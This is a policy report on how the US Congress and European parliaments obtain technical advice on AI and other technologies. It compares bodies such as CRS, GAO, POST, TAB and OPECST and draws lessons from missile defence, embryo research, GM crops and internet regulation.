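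Members gave duplication as one reason for closing OTA, and it remains a fair objection because CRS and STAA already give quick technical answers. A new office would add little by summarising the same published research within two weeks. It would add more by quickly giving any member an expert opinion, which CRS avoids and STAA rarely has time to do.

How much of this a new office could do depends on its budget. GAO spends about $270,000 a year per staff member, including overheads. At that rate, $6 million would pay for about 22 people. If each of the 535 voting members asked one question a year, each staff member would have to answer one roughly every two weeks, leaving no time for longer studies. The Federation of American Scientists' team of 100 would cost about $27 million. An office with $100 million a year could employ about 370 people, nearly as many as CRS has policy analysts and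 attorneys, but a House committee has just voted to cut GAO's budget by $200 million. About $6 million is therefore more realistic, and it would be better spent on a few specialists in subjects such as AI than on an office that tries to cover all of science.

Funding alone would not create demand for technical advice, and few ordinary members sought it from OTA. GAO has started reaching out to members who do not lead committees by assigning them senior officials as "ambassadors." It also holds talks in a House office building, and by early 2025 staff from 59 members' offices, about one in nine, had attended. Letting any member ask questions, as the Tech CONNECT draft does, would remove the barrier that kept most members from using OTA. Staff on loan to committees might help more, since they would be there when somebody needed an answer.

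A stronger method would be for Congress to require a short technical review of any bill that sets rules for frontier AI, much as it already requires a Congressional Budget Office estimate for committee bills that affect spending. The Tech CONNECT draft contains no such step, and H.R. 10946's sponsors have not advertised one. A compulsory review would slow bills down and annoy their authors, but it would give the office regular work and members a reason to notice if it closed.

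### A test case: is a developer's safety testing adequate?

Suppose a company is about to release a powerful new model, and a House committee asks whether the company's safety testing is adequate. The table gives estimates of what each body could provide to the committee, based on its powers and usual way of working. The last three bodies do not yet exist.

| Body | In two weeks | In a year |
|---|---|---|
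| CRS | A confidential memo on what the law requires, what the company has published and what critics say, with questions for witnesses | A public report comparing developers' practices and the options for a law |
| STAA | A briefing on what the tests can prove and which ones are missing | Much or all of an assessment of safety testing across the industry, or an audit of federal agencies that test models |
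| Congressional Office of Technology | A short written opinion, perhaps from somebody who has run such tests | One or two longer studies, after the first visiting scientists have left |
| Tech CONNECT office | An adviser on loan to the committee, and a request for federal agencies' test results | An assessment, if Congress pays for enough staff |
| C-TECH | Training in how to search the company's documents with AI | More training, but no view on the tests |

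The committee would first have to say what the tests should be adequate for. Testing that is good enough for a model that writes marketing copy may be far too weak for one that can break into computer networks. CRS could set out possible standards in two weeks, but only someone with technical experience could judge whether the company's results meet one. The new office would be most useful for judging the results, provided its expert was not on leave from the company or a competitor. A year-long study would come too late for this release but could still help the committee write rules for later models.

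All five bodies would struggle to see private companies' internal test results. GAO has special legal access to federal agencies' information, including classified material, and the Tech CONNECT draft would give its adviser a more limited right to ask agencies for information. Neither includes a general right to see companies' test results. The committee could subpoena the results itself and pass them to its advisers.

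A revived OTA might be able to demand evidence directly, because the subpoena power in the 1972 Act is still law. The 2023 version of the revival bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act*, would have renamed the old office and revised its duties rather than create a new one. If H.R. 10946 does the same and keeps the subpoena power, the office could obtain evidence that STAA lacked in its 2025 study.

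## How do European parliaments get technical advice?

Several European parliaments set up their own versions of OTA and, unlike Congress, kept them. More than 20 institutions that advise parliaments on technology now work together in the European Parliamentary Technology Assessment network (EPTA), according to TAB (2026), the German member. The UK Parliament employs its own researchers in POST. The Bundestag pays outside institutes to run TAB. In France, members of parliament write the assessments themselves, in an office called OPECST.

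| | POST (UK) | TAB (Germany) | OPECST (France) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the topics | POST's head, with advice from a cross-party board | One member from each parliamentary group, by consensus | The two chambers, their committees and the office itself |
| Who does the work | 13 permanent staff and about 30 visiting PhD students a year | Researchers at the institutes that hold the contract | 18 deputies and 18 senators, with a few officials |
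| Money | Part of Parliament's own research service | About €2.6 million a year from 2017 | The two chambers' budgets |
| Length of a study | Three to six months | About two months for one urgent paper, often a year or more for a full study | Several months to more than a year |
| How a party outside government gets a topic considered | Any member can suggest one | Any parliamentary group can propose one | Through its group leader, or 60 deputies or 40 senators |

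### POST: researchers inside Parliament

A group of British parliamentarians founded the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) in 1989. It serves both Houses and works alongside the House of Commons Library, whose roughly 100 specialists answer members' everyday questions. POST's head describes its methods in detail in *The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology* (Bennett, 2026).

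Members, their staff and committee teams can suggest topics to POST. Its staff check that nobody else in Parliament is covering the subject, then rank the suggestions by usefulness, timing and whether POST's method would add anything. They take a shortlist to a board of MPs, peers and outside experts, on which the parties have seats in proportion to their strength in Parliament. The board advises, but under POST's *Editorial policy* the head and the authors decide what to cover. An opposition MP can therefore suggest a topic without a committee chair's permission, but cannot insist on it. At OTA, an ordinary member of Congress could not suggest a topic without that permission.

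A PhD student on a 13-week placement usually researches and drafts the briefing, called a POSTnote, under the supervision of a permanent adviser. The student reviews the literature, interviews up to 15 people and finishes a first draft by week eight. Two parliamentary colleagues check it for impartiality. Outside reviewers, including the relevant government department and every contributor named in the text, then have ten working days to comment. A POSTnote has at most 3,600 words plus a summary. It normally describes the opposition parties' policies as well as the government's, and POST adds no conclusions or recommendations of its own.

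Research funders pay the students on placement at POST, which keeps its costs down. Thirty 13-week placements add up to about seven and a half years of work, nearly as much as POST's eight permanent research staff provide in a year. But the main author of a briefing has often left by the time a committee wants to ask about it. The permanent staff answer such questions in confidence and refer broader ones to the Library.

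### TAB: an institute under contract

A motion to create a German technology assessment office came before the Bundestag in April 1973, but the parties argued over the design for years, and the office, TAB, did not open until 1990 (TAB, *History of TA in the German Bundestag*). The Bundestag chose to hire an institution outside its own administration to give members access to existing expertise and reduce the risk of party influence, according to its handbook (Bundestag, 2025). The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) has run TAB from the start but has to compete for the contract. Its current contract lasts until August 2028 (KIT, 2023).

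In the German Bundestag, each parliamentary group, large or small, appoints one member to a panel of rapporteurs for the technology assessment office, TAB. The panel prepares every decision about TAB's work, from the choice of topics to the acceptance of finished reports, and decides by consensus. In spring 2026 the groups and committees made about 50 proposals. On 24 June the research committee approved three full projects and nine short studies, to run until the end of 2027. TAB will write short briefs on six more topics.

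The consensus rule gives the smallest opposition group the same say as the chancellor's party. Because any group can block a study, a topic that would embarrass one party probably has little chance of being chosen. The rule may also favour broad questions over the precise ones a party needs answered before it can propose an amendment.

KIT's *Bundestag will mehr wissenschaftliche Beratung* (2016) reports that the budget of TAB, the German parliament's technology assessment office, would rise 25% to about €2.6 million from 2017. That is roughly half of the $6 million that supporters want for a new office in Congress. In 2024 and 2025, TAB completed eight full projects, six short studies and 18 briefs of about ten pages each. Its full reports set out options for lawmakers. Once the committee accepts them, they become official Bundestag papers and enter parliamentary debate (TAB, 2025).

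Elections interrupt this work. After the early election of February 2025, the rapporteurs did not resume their monthly meetings until September, when they turned to a series of reports that were ready for acceptance.

### OPECST: members as assessors

The French parliament created OPECST by law in 1983. Its 36 members come from both chambers, roughly in proportion to party strength. A committee or a chamber's governing bureau can formally request a study, and the bureau can do so on behalf of the leader of a political group, 60 deputies or 40 senators. OPECST then appoints a few of its own members as rapporteurs. They hold hearings, visit laboratories and draft a report with recommendations, and the full office votes on whether to publish it. A council of scientists advises the office.

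OPECST's rapporteurs can inspect documents in government bodies. If they meet resistance, OPECST can ask for the powers of a committee of inquiry for up to six months. POST and TAB have no such power. This matters for AI because, as GAO found in the United States, developers often don't share the most useful technical information.

Another advantage of the French model is that members of parties outside government can write the reports. Three rapporteurs signed OPECST's main study of AI, *ChatGPT, et après ?* (Sabatou, Chaize and Narassiguin, 2024). Two of them, Alexandre Sabatou of the National Rally and Corinne Narassiguin of the Socialists, belonged to parties outside the government of the day. The third, Patrick Chaize, belongs to the Republicans, who were in government.

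### Mixed models

The European Parliament's Panel for the Future of Science and Technology, known as STOA, combines the French and German approaches. Any Member of the European Parliament (MEP) can propose a topic. MEPs choose which topics to study, and outside researchers usually carry out the studies under contract. In 2019 the panel set up a Centre for Artificial Intelligence to inform the Parliament's work on AI.

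The Dutch Rathenau Institute, founded in 1986, is more independent of parliament. Its own board sets the work programme, the education ministry provides most of its funding, and it tries to inform public debate as well as politicians. Dutch projects on EPTA's current list include a study of digital autonomy.

Finland's Committee for the Future began in 1993 and became permanent in 2000. Its 17 members are all MPs, and their main duty is to reply to a report on the future that the government writes once each parliamentary term. The committee rarely handles bills, which leaves it time for long-term questions that other committees neglect but gives it little direct influence over the wording of laws.

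### What they have written about AI

TAB showed that a parliamentary office can move quickly. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and TAB's rapporteurs commissioned a study of it in February 2023. The research committee published the study on 21 April, less than five months after ChatGPT's release, and questioned experts in public five days later, according to TAB's *Study on ChatGPT for the German Bundestag* (2023).

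The study, *ChatGPT und andere Computermodelle zur Sprachverarbeitung* (Albrecht, 2023), warned that ChatGPT's answers were often false and hard to check because they were well written and came without sources. It covered phishing, disinformation, bias, jobs and education, and noted that a few wealthy companies increasingly controlled development. Albrecht considered openness about training data and model behaviour, labels for AI-generated text and protection of users' data especially urgent. Because the technology was so new, the study mostly offered questions for further debate instead of detailed policy options. Government officials had already used ChatGPT to help answer a written question from Nicole Gohlke, an opposition MP, and admitted this only afterwards.

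The study has no chapter on loss of control. The March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems appears only in a footnote, alongside two critical responses. This is partly because the rapporteurs had asked mainly about the free version of ChatGPT. But OpenAI had released the more capable GPT-4 five weeks before the study came out, and a study of the whole field would have needed to cover more about where the field was heading.

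TAB has since moved closer to catastrophic risk. One of its projects, still running in May 2026, examines how AI and biotechnology together could contribute to the spread of biological weapons. A short study covered deepfakes, and a brief on software agents discussed privacy, trust and regulation. The programme the Bundestag approved in June 2026 includes a project on the potential and risks of AI agents. TAB's parent institute already knew the subject well, having helped the Austrian Academy of Sciences write a brief for the Austrian parliament in May 2025. ÖAW-ITA's *KI-Agenten* (2025) explained that agents can pursue goals without close human supervision. Agents have improved so quickly that TAB will need to update its findings until publication.

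In France, the 2024 report *ChatGPT, et après ?* covered recent developments in AI as a whole. It made 18 recommendations, five of them for the AI summit that Paris hosted in February 2025, according to Web Radio R212. OPECST's summary of the report begins by mentioning both "irrational" anxieties about AI and excessive expectations, and calls for democratic control of the technology. The opening does not specify which anxieties are irrational, so it is not a judgment on loss of control, but it could lead a hurried reader to dismiss the whole subject. In the 2025–26 session, Sabatou and Narassiguin led a follow-up OPECST hearing on reasoning models and on "world models", which learn to simulate their surroundings.

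POST's recent AI briefings deal with more immediate problems, such as AI in the workplace, facial recognition in policing and the use of AI to defend against cyberattacks. Science in Parliament (2026), the journal of a cross-party group at Westminster, lists eight POSTnotes and 12 shorter articles from spring 2026, along with ten forthcoming topics. None of them is about frontier AI or loss of control. One of the articles does explain another uncertain and irreversible danger, climate tipping points, and a similar piece on loss of control would fit POST's format well.

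EPTA's joint report for 2024 covered AI and democracy, including elections, public debate and parliaments' own use of AI. TAB wrote the German chapter and translated the summary for the Bundestag. Sharing work like this could save small offices a good deal of effort on frontier AI, because the models are the same in every country.

Of all this work, only TAB's bioweapons project is mainly about a catastrophic danger from AI, and none of it is mainly about loss of control. The way the offices choose topics probably contributes to this. They respond to members' requests, and members hear far more from voters about jobs and schools than about AI systems that escape human control.

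### Who uses the work

Select committees, the cross-party groups that examine the government's work, are POST's most important users. Bennett reports that they use its briefings to find facts and figures, define terms and choose subjects for inquiries, and sometimes quote them in their conclusions to strengthen their case to the government. From January to July 2025, 54 debates, committee reports and Library briefings cited POST's work. Three members cited it in a single debate on AI in schools.

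Those 54 citations undercount the use of POST's work, because members often draw on a briefing without naming it. They also don't show whether a briefing changed anyone's mind. A systematic review by Ouimet and colleagues (2023), which Bennett summarises, distinguishes three ways lawmakers use research: to decide, to think a subject through, or to support a position they already hold. A citation in a committee report could reflect any of these.

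In Germany, Bundestag records show that the research committee led on five of TAB's reports between 2017 and March 2022, the health and environment committees on three each, and the economic and labour committees on one each. So TAB's work reaches well beyond the members who commission it, although a committee can take charge of a report and do nothing with it.

TAB's website had more than 75,000 visitors in 2025, up from about 50,000 the year before, and AI and digital technology were among the most popular subjects. TAB admits that these figures do not measure how closely anyone read the reports. Many of the visitors were probably not members of parliament.

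### How the models compare

POST does well on salience, or relevance at the time of a decision, because any member can suggest a topic and a briefing takes months instead of years. Its open procedure and party-balanced board also make it legitimate. Its credibility depends heavily on the reviewers, since a student has only 13 weeks to master the subject. That is enough time to summarise settled research, but short for judging whether a company's safety tests support its claims. An opposition party also has to work out its own policy from the evidence, because POST makes no recommendations.

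TAB is stronger on credibility because it employs specialist researchers and commissions expert reports. Its consensus rule also makes it hard for any party to call a finished study partisan. It is weaker on relevance because full studies are slow and the programme is fixed long in advance. TAB can avoid this problem when all the parties want an answer quickly, as it did with the ChatGPT study.

OPECST's reports have a ready audience because the legislators who write them vote on legislation and can argue for their recommendations in both chambers. Members from rival parties also have to agree on a text, which gives it legitimacy. Credibility is harder to secure because few of these legislators are specialists in the subject, and a rapporteur who hears mainly from sceptics or from AI companies may not notice what is missing.

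### The Danish closure

A technology assessment office can lose its state funding even when its methods are respected. The Danish Board of Technology, set up in the mid-1980s, became known abroad for its consensus conferences, at which a panel of ordinary citizens questioned experts and wrote recommendations. Other countries copied these conferences, but the Danish state withdrew the board's funding from 2012. The board became an independent non-profit foundation that relies on income from projects.

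Like OTA, the board had a strong reputation among specialists, but closing it could save little money. Much of its work was for the public, so probably few Danish MPs needed it from week to week. It also depended on a government grant, which ministers could cut. The Rathenau Institute has the same weakness, because a ministry pays for most of its work. POST, TAB and OPECST get their money from the parliaments they serve, so a minister alone cannot cut them off, but a government with a loyal majority could.

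## How well did legislatures judge earlier technologies?

Most of the advice legislatures have received on AI is too recent to judge by its results. Missile defence, embryo research, genetically modified (GM) crops and the internet have long enough histories to compare what experts told lawmakers with what happened afterwards.

### Missile defence

In March 1983 President Reagan called for research into a defence that would end the threat from Soviet nuclear missiles. Critics nicknamed the resulting programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), "Star Wars" because it relied on lasers and other weapons in space. OTA expected Congress to ask about it and hired Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became defence secretary, to write a background paper. The Pentagon and other departments gave him full access to classified studies.

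*Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space* (Carter, 1984) concluded that a near-perfect missile defence was too unlikely to be the basis for public expectations or government policy. A few warheads could destroy a city, so a shield for the population had to stop almost all of them, and the Soviet Union could adapt. Space weapons would work best while a missile's engines were still burning, which took about five minutes for the largest Soviet missile. Pentagon studies had found that a missile could finish burning in under a minute if it carried 25% less payload. It would then still be inside the atmosphere, where some beams could not reach it.

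Carter was much less definite about a partial defence. Its value depended on what one thought nuclear weapons were for, and the administration had not explained how much protection it wanted, so there was no standard to measure the technology against.

Two senators, one from each party, had asked for the paper before a hearing in April 1984. When the Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw it that June, OTA's director sent the paper and the Pentagon's criticisms to three outside reviewers, who all advised him not to withdraw it. In *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment*, a Heritage Foundation critique, Warner (1984) objected that all three were unsympathetic to missile defence. But two of them had served in the defence establishment, one as an Air Force general and the other as a Pentagon under-secretary. Warner had a stronger case on procedure. The paper cost $29,700, just under the $30,000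 that the director could spend without board approval, so OTA's board never voted on it. OTA also published it without a formal security clearance.

Congress responded by passing a law that required the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to study whether SDI was feasible, including its software. OTA's *SDI* (1988) estimated that the first version might destroy anything from a few Soviet warheads to "a modest fraction" of them. OTA also saw a significant probability that the software would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in a war, losing at least 90% of the system's performance. Large systems such as the telephone network became dependable only after long use and many repairs, and nobody could rehearse a nuclear war. SDI officials replied that they could test the software adequately and that the military had deployed earlier systems without complete testing.

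OTA delivered the classified version in August 1987 but could not release a public version until May 1988, because the Defense Department was slow to agree on what it could include. The department never approved the last three chapters, which covered ways to defeat the system, so OTA left them out.

Congress kept paying for research, but gave much less than the president wanted. For 1987, the Senate Appropriations Committee voted 26 to 1 to approve $3.4 billion of the $4.8 billion requested (Los Angeles Times, *Senate Committee Cuts 'Star Wars' Funding*). The administration then asked for about $37 billion over the five years from 1988 (Congressional Budget Office, 1987). *Time* later reported that spending had totaled $20.2 billion over seven years and that the Senate had voted to make an early decision on deployment almost impossible. The United States never built the system.

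OTA's advice was consistent with these decisions, but it is hard to say how much it contributed to them. The federal deficit, a treaty restricting missile defences and the end of the Cold War all favoured the same decisions, and the American Physical Society published its own sceptical study of beam weapons in 1987.

Carter's main conclusion still looks right. In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated the cost of a national missile shield like the one President Trump has ordered, known as Golden Dome. CBO's hypothetical design would need 7,800 satellites to stop about ten intercontinental missiles launched at nearly the same time, and a full-scale Russian or Chinese attack would overwhelm it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*. OTA's prediction about the software has never been tested. Supporters of SDI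 argue, as the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archive* (2023) does, that its research led to today's more limited missile defences. This is consistent with the broad agreement OTA reported that much of the research was worthwhile.

Congress may now know less about Golden Dome than it knew about the Strategic Defense Initiative. At a hearing in September 2026, senators and analysts complained that they lacked information about the programme, and a Congressional Budget Office (CBO) official said the programme's office had first briefed CBO only five days earlier (Novelly, 2026, *Senators question Golden Dome feasibility*). CBO therefore had to base its cost estimate on a design of its own, and the general in charge rejects the figure.

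### Human embryos

Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born in 1978. The British government later appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to recommend rules. Its 16 members included scientists, doctors, lawyers, a social worker and a theologian, and they disagreed most about research on embryos (The Biomedical Scientist).

*Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report* (Franklin, 2019) describes how the Warnock committee chose a biological marker in November 1983 as the basis for a limit on embryo research. The marker was the primitive streak, a line of cells that appears about 15 days after fertilisation and shows where the body will form. Until then an embryo can split into twins, so some people argue that it is not yet an individual. The committee's 1984 report proposed banning research beyond 14 days and creating a statutory body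 to license clinics and laboratories. Three members dissented, opposing all embryo research.

MPs at first sided with the dissenters. In February 1985 they voted by 238 to 66 for a bill from Enoch Powell, a former Conservative minister, that would have banned the research. The bill ran out of parliamentary time, and the government did not introduce its own until late 1989.

Scientists used those years to campaign among MPs, and the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a voluntary licensing body. Lord Mackay, the minister who took the eventual bill through the Lords, recalled that this body tried out Warnock's proposed structures and that its experience shaped the law (Parallel Parliament's *In Vitro Fertilisation* (2018)).

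The government took no side on embryo research and let MPs vote by conscience on whether to ban or license it. On 23 April 1990 the Commons rejected a ban by 366 votes to 195, according to *Embryo Experiments 1990 vote*, a page from the Christian Institute, which opposes the research. Four days earlier, doctors in London had reported the first pregnancies from embryos screened to avoid inherited disease, which gave MPs a concrete benefit to weigh.

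Britain's 1990 Act put the 14-day limit on embryo research into law and created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) to handle licences. In the United States, a government report had proposed the same limit in 1979, but the limit never became law there (Baker Institute's *The Warnock Report and International Human Embryo Research Policies*).

Parliament used a similar method for mitochondrial donation, which replaces a mother's faulty mitochondria (the parts of a cell that supply its energy) with a donor's. In 2008 it let ministers permit the technique through regulations that both Houses would have to approve. The HFEA convened an expert panel, which reviewed the evidence three times between 2011 and 2014. It found no evidence that the technique was unsafe, but asked for more experiments. The HFEA also consulted the public, POST briefed members, and the Commons science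 committee questioned experts. Patients' families and the Wellcome Trust, which funded the research, lobbied in favour. The Church of England thought it was too early to decide.

In February 2015 the Commons approved the regulations by 382 votes to 128 after a 90-minute debate, and the Lords agreed by 280 to 48. That was far too little time to examine the biology from scratch, but members could rely on several years of reviews. They also left the decision on each patient to the HFEA. Ten years later, doctors in Newcastle reported the births of eight babies, all healthy at birth. Some carried low levels of the faulty mitochondria, a possibility the panel had warned about. Nobody yet knows how they will fare as adults.

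The 14-day limit has lasted, but it now constrains research more. In 1984 nobody could keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for two weeks, but by 2016 researchers could do so for almost that long. In 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent ethics body, urged the government to update the Act because scientific advances were testing its boundaries.

### Genetically modified crops in Europe

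European law required a safety assessment before anyone could grow or sell a genetically modified (GM) crop. In 1997 the European Commission approved an insect-resistant maize after its scientific committees found no safety reason to reject it, although most member governments had opposed it. The European Parliament condemned the decision by 407 votes to 2. From late 1998 to 2004 the EU approved no new GM crops, and in 2006 a World Trade Organization panel found that the delay broke trade rules.

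Lawmakers had plenty of favourable advice on GM crops. A House of Lords committee concluded in 1999 that the potential benefits outweighed the risks if regulation was strong. But official assurances about food had lost much of their credibility. In 1996 British ministers, after years of insisting that beef was safe, had admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to people.

In 2003 the British government tried to settle the question of GM crops with a scientific review, an economic study and a national debate called "GM Nation?". The reviewers found that the health risk from GM foods then on sale was very low, though they were less sure about effects on farmland. In the debate, about 37,000 people returned questionnaires, and more than half said they never wanted GM crops grown in Britain. These people had chosen to take part, and a separate national survey found many more undecided.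 But people in smaller groups, recruited to avoid this problem, became more worried as they learned more, so ministers could not reasonably blame the opposition on ignorance.

Large field trials then showed that GM beet and spring oilseed rape left less food for wildlife than conventional varieties, because farmers could kill weeds more thoroughly. GM maize left more food than conventional maize. The government approved one type of GM maize in March 2004, with conditions, but its maker abandoned it within weeks.

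The assessors had asked whether a GM crop was more dangerous than an ordinary one. Around 2000, focus groups run by Claire Marris, Brian Wynne and other researchers in five European countries showed that many people cared about other questions, such as who needed the crops, who would profit, and whether the authorities would admit a mistake. More safety data could not answer these questions. Nobody with authority had asked members of parliament to vote on them separately, so governments that disliked GM crops had to present their objections as scientific ones.

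In 2015, a new EU law let each government ban the cultivation of genetically modified crops for reasons such as land use or farm policy, without claiming that a crop was unsafe. The European Parliament passed it by 480 votes to 159. Seventeen countries soon opted out for their whole territory, and Belgium and the UK did so for part of theirs. Many scientists disliked the law because it let governments disregard safety assessments, but it also let governments be more honest about their reasons than the old arrangement did.

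The health advice on GM foods has held up well. In 2016 the US National Academies found no sound evidence that they were riskier to eat than conventional foods. They also found that herbicide-resistant weeds had become a serious problem for farmers, so critics were right that GM crops could cause farming problems even if the food was safe.

### Computing, the internet and social media

Congress had a study of AI as early as February 1985. *Information Technology R&D* (1985), by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), treated AI as one of four case studies, alongside computer architecture, fibre optics and software engineering. The two House committees that requested the report had asked about the state of research, so OTA concentrated on funding, skilled workers, research institutions and foreign competition. It noted that the Defense Department provided nearly 80% of direct government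 funding for information technology research. OTA expected military uses to include battlefield management, fully automated weapons and AI advisers for pilots.

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) identified why governments would want AI, but the technology has since changed. *Selected Case Studies in Information Technology Research and Development*, the chapter containing the AI case, paid particular attention to expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. The market for them collapsed within a few years, and today's leading systems learn from data instead. In 1985 nobody could have told Congress which safety rules would suit the AI of the 2020s.

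Congress then made some of its most important internet laws with little technical advice. In June 1995, while debating a telecommunications bill, the Senate voted 84 to 16 to ban indecent material online where children could see it. The Supreme Court struck down most of the ban in 1997, partly because most websites had no practical way to check a visitor's age. The Court also noted that Congress had held no hearings on the law's special problems. Section 230 of the same law survived. It protects websites from most liability for what their users post, and it later covered social networks, which Congress had not foreseen.

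In April 2018, after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users, 44 senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, for about five hours. Senator Orrin Hatch, who had once sat on OTA's board, asked how Facebook made money if users did not pay. Zuckerberg replied, "Senator, we run ads." The exchange became the standard example of an ignorant Congress, but Hatch may well have known the answer, since he had just asked whether Facebook would always be free.

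Other senators came better prepared. Richard Blumenthal produced the terms of service of the app that had collected the data. The terms allowed the app's maker to sell users' information, and Zuckerberg admitted he had never seen them. But each senator had only five minutes, so few could follow up on an evasive answer.

Bills for a general federal privacy law failed in Congress in 2022 and 2024, mainly because members disagreed about whether it should override state laws and whether individuals could sue. Better technical advice would not have resolved either dispute. The EU's data protection law took effect in May 2018. EU lawmakers had spent four years negotiating it and could leave enforcement to existing national data protection authorities.

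### When advice was used

| Technology | Time before the decision | Regulator to handle detail | Expert agreement | Main dispute | What lawmakers did with the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defence | Several years | None outside the Pentagon | Strong on a perfect shield, weak on a partial one | Feasibility and nuclear strategy | Funded research, but not deployment |
| Embryos | 12 years from the first IVF birth to the Act | A voluntary body, then the HFEA | Strong on the biology | Values | Followed it closely |
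| GM crops | Several years, but crops were on sale before the main public debates | EU approval system, which many governments opposed | Strong on food safety, weaker on farmland | Values and trust | Often overrode it |
| Internet | Little in 1995, more by 2018 | Some privacy powers in the US, stronger ones in the EU | Weak on social effects | Values and commercial interests | Sought little in the US |

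Delay helped most when people used the time to build something. The five-year delay after Powell's bill let scientists show MPs a working licensing system, while six years without new GM approvals changed few minds. Delegation also helped, because it let MPs vote on a principle without settling every technical detail. The 2015 vote on mitochondrial donation is the best example.

Governments blocked GM crops even though scientists agreed about the safety of GM food, so expert agreement was not enough to settle policy. Advice could still be useful when people disagreed about values. Warnock's committee included people with different moral views and proposed a compromise on the moral question, which Parliament could accept or reject. By contrast, the bodies that assessed GM crops mostly answered a narrower question than the one dividing the public.

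These lessons come from four well-known, hand-picked cases, and it is easy to find conditions that fit so few. Nobody can know what lawmakers would have decided without the advice. Congress might have cut SDI's budget anyway, and British scientists' lobbying may have mattered more than Warnock's reasoning. The Commons votes of 1985 and 1990 are the closest thing to a comparison, but an election changed the membership between them.

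### Do these conditions hold for AI?

Legislatures have less time to make laws on AI than Parliament had on embryos, because the most capable models change within months. They can gain time by copying the approach of the mitochondrial donation law, which set the principle in 2008 and left the details to regulations that Parliament approved later.

Governments have only partly built regulators for AI. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models but does not license them. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand information from developers of general-purpose models and fine them. Some US states now require reports or audits, but the United States has no federal AI regulator equivalent to the UK's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA).

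Experts largely agree that criminals can misuse AI for fraud and hacking, but they disagree about how likely a lasting loss of control over AI is. A committee could therefore get firm advice on some risks and conflicting advice on the most serious one. The disputes also involve both facts and values. Tests can show whether a model helps a novice make a weapon, but not how much risk the public should accept in return for better medicines, or who should decide. Members should debate those questions openly instead of waiting for safety tests to settle them.

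AI also has no stable marker like the primitive streak, which appears at about the same age in every human embryo. Any limit based on computing power will go out of date, so legislatures would do better to write the limit's purpose into law and let a regulator change the number.

Access to evidence may be the hardest condition to meet. Carter could judge missile defence in 1984 because the government had given him access to its classified studies, though it disliked his conclusions. GAO had no such access to AI companies' information when it studied generative AI, and CBO had little evidence when it estimated the cost of Golden Dome. If legislatures want firm conclusions about frontier models, they will probably need to give their advisers a legal right to see the companies' test results, with protection for trade secrets.

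## What do staff and fellows with technical training change?

A legal right to see AI companies' test results would be of little use to a legislature without people who can interpret them. In Congress that job falls to staff, who also write most of the bills. Few staffers have scientific training, and many leave after a couple of years. Outside groups try to fill the gap by lending fellows to Congress and running courses for its existing staff.

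### Who writes the bills

A bill usually starts in a member's office. An aide studies the problem, drafts the text, sometimes from a lobbyist's version, and looks for other members to support it. If a committee takes up the bill, committee staff take over, as Kao and Ji (2025) explain in *Puppetmasters or Pawns?*. They run the hearings and prepare the markup, the session where members amend the text. For an AI bill, an aide might have to choose the witnesses, work out whether a company's objection to a definition has any substance, and rewrite the definition before members vote on it.

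Some committee aides are legal experts who spent years in federal agencies, and others have worked in Congress for more than a decade, according to LegBranch's *How committee staffers clear the runway for legislative action in Congress*. Members' own offices have less experience to draw on. Each House member can hire up to 18 full-time staff, but only about a quarter of House personal staff work on legislation. That leaves four or five people per office to cover every subject Congress deals with.

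On average, House personal staff between 2016 and 2022 earned just under $45,000 a year and stayed in Congress for just over two years. The pay figure includes receptionists and people who answer constituents' letters, so a senior policy aide earns more, but an experienced engineer at a leading AI company can earn several hundred thousand dollars a year in salary and shares. Only 2% of congressional staff have doctorates, according to *Building Science and Technology Expertise in Congress* (2023), a report from the Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University. Doctorates are a rough measure of technical skill, since many good software engineers don't have one.

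The legislative branch also employed several thousand fewer people in 2015 than in the 1980s. Committees have 33% fewer staff than in 1994, according to the R Street Institute's *Republicans' cognitive dissonance about Congress*. The House Science Committee, which handles much of the legislation on research and technology, lost nearly 45% of its staff between 1994 and 2016. GAO lost nearly 35% of its staff and CRS more than 27% from 1994 to 2015. CRS also stopped lending its experts to committees, which had been a cheap way to give a committee a specialist for a few months.

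Senior staff notice the shortage. The Congressional Management Foundation's *State of the Congress* (2017) reported that 81% of 184 senior House and Senate staffers surveyed called access to high-quality, nonpartisan policy expertise "very important", but only 24% were "very satisfied" with what they had. That gap is large, although "very satisfied" is a high bar and the survey dates from 2016, before GAO set up its science team.

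The Brennan Center gives an example of what can happen when Congress lacks technical expertise. Between 2005 and 2011, Congress spent nearly $1 billion on a "virtual fence" of sensors, radars and cameras along the Mexican border. Boeing, the contractor, told Congress in 2007 that the system used proven technology. Signs of technical trouble were already apparent that year, but Congress seems never to have raised them in its oversight of the project. The fence did not work properly, and the government cancelled it in 2011. An engineer on a committee's staff could have asked what Boeing had tested, though that might not have saved the money.

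British MPs have much smaller teams, typically two to five people, who spend much of their time on constituents' problems. Select committees can appoint specialist advisers, usually academics, and pay them by the day to help with an inquiry. An adviser can suggest witnesses and questions and comment on the draft report, but usually leaves when the inquiry ends. This arrangement suits a committee that examines AI policy every few years better than an opposition spokesperson who has to respond to a government bill within days.

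### Whether good staff make a difference

Aides do not sign the bills they write, so it is hard to separate their work from their boss's. Kao and Ji addressed this by tracking aides who moved between offices. If an office introduces fewer bills after an aide leaves, and the aide's new office introduces more, the aide probably deserves some of the credit. They used House payroll records from 2016 to 2022, which covered about 15,000 staffers, about 2,800 of whom had moved between offices.

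In one study, staff accounted for at least 40% of the gap in the number of bills between high-output and low-output offices. An office's output changed as soon as an aide arrived, and the change lasted until the aide left. Output had not been rising beforehand, so it is unlikely that good aides were just joining offices that were already improving. Aides who became chiefs of staff contributed less to legislation than before, so promoting technical specialists into management could waste their skills.

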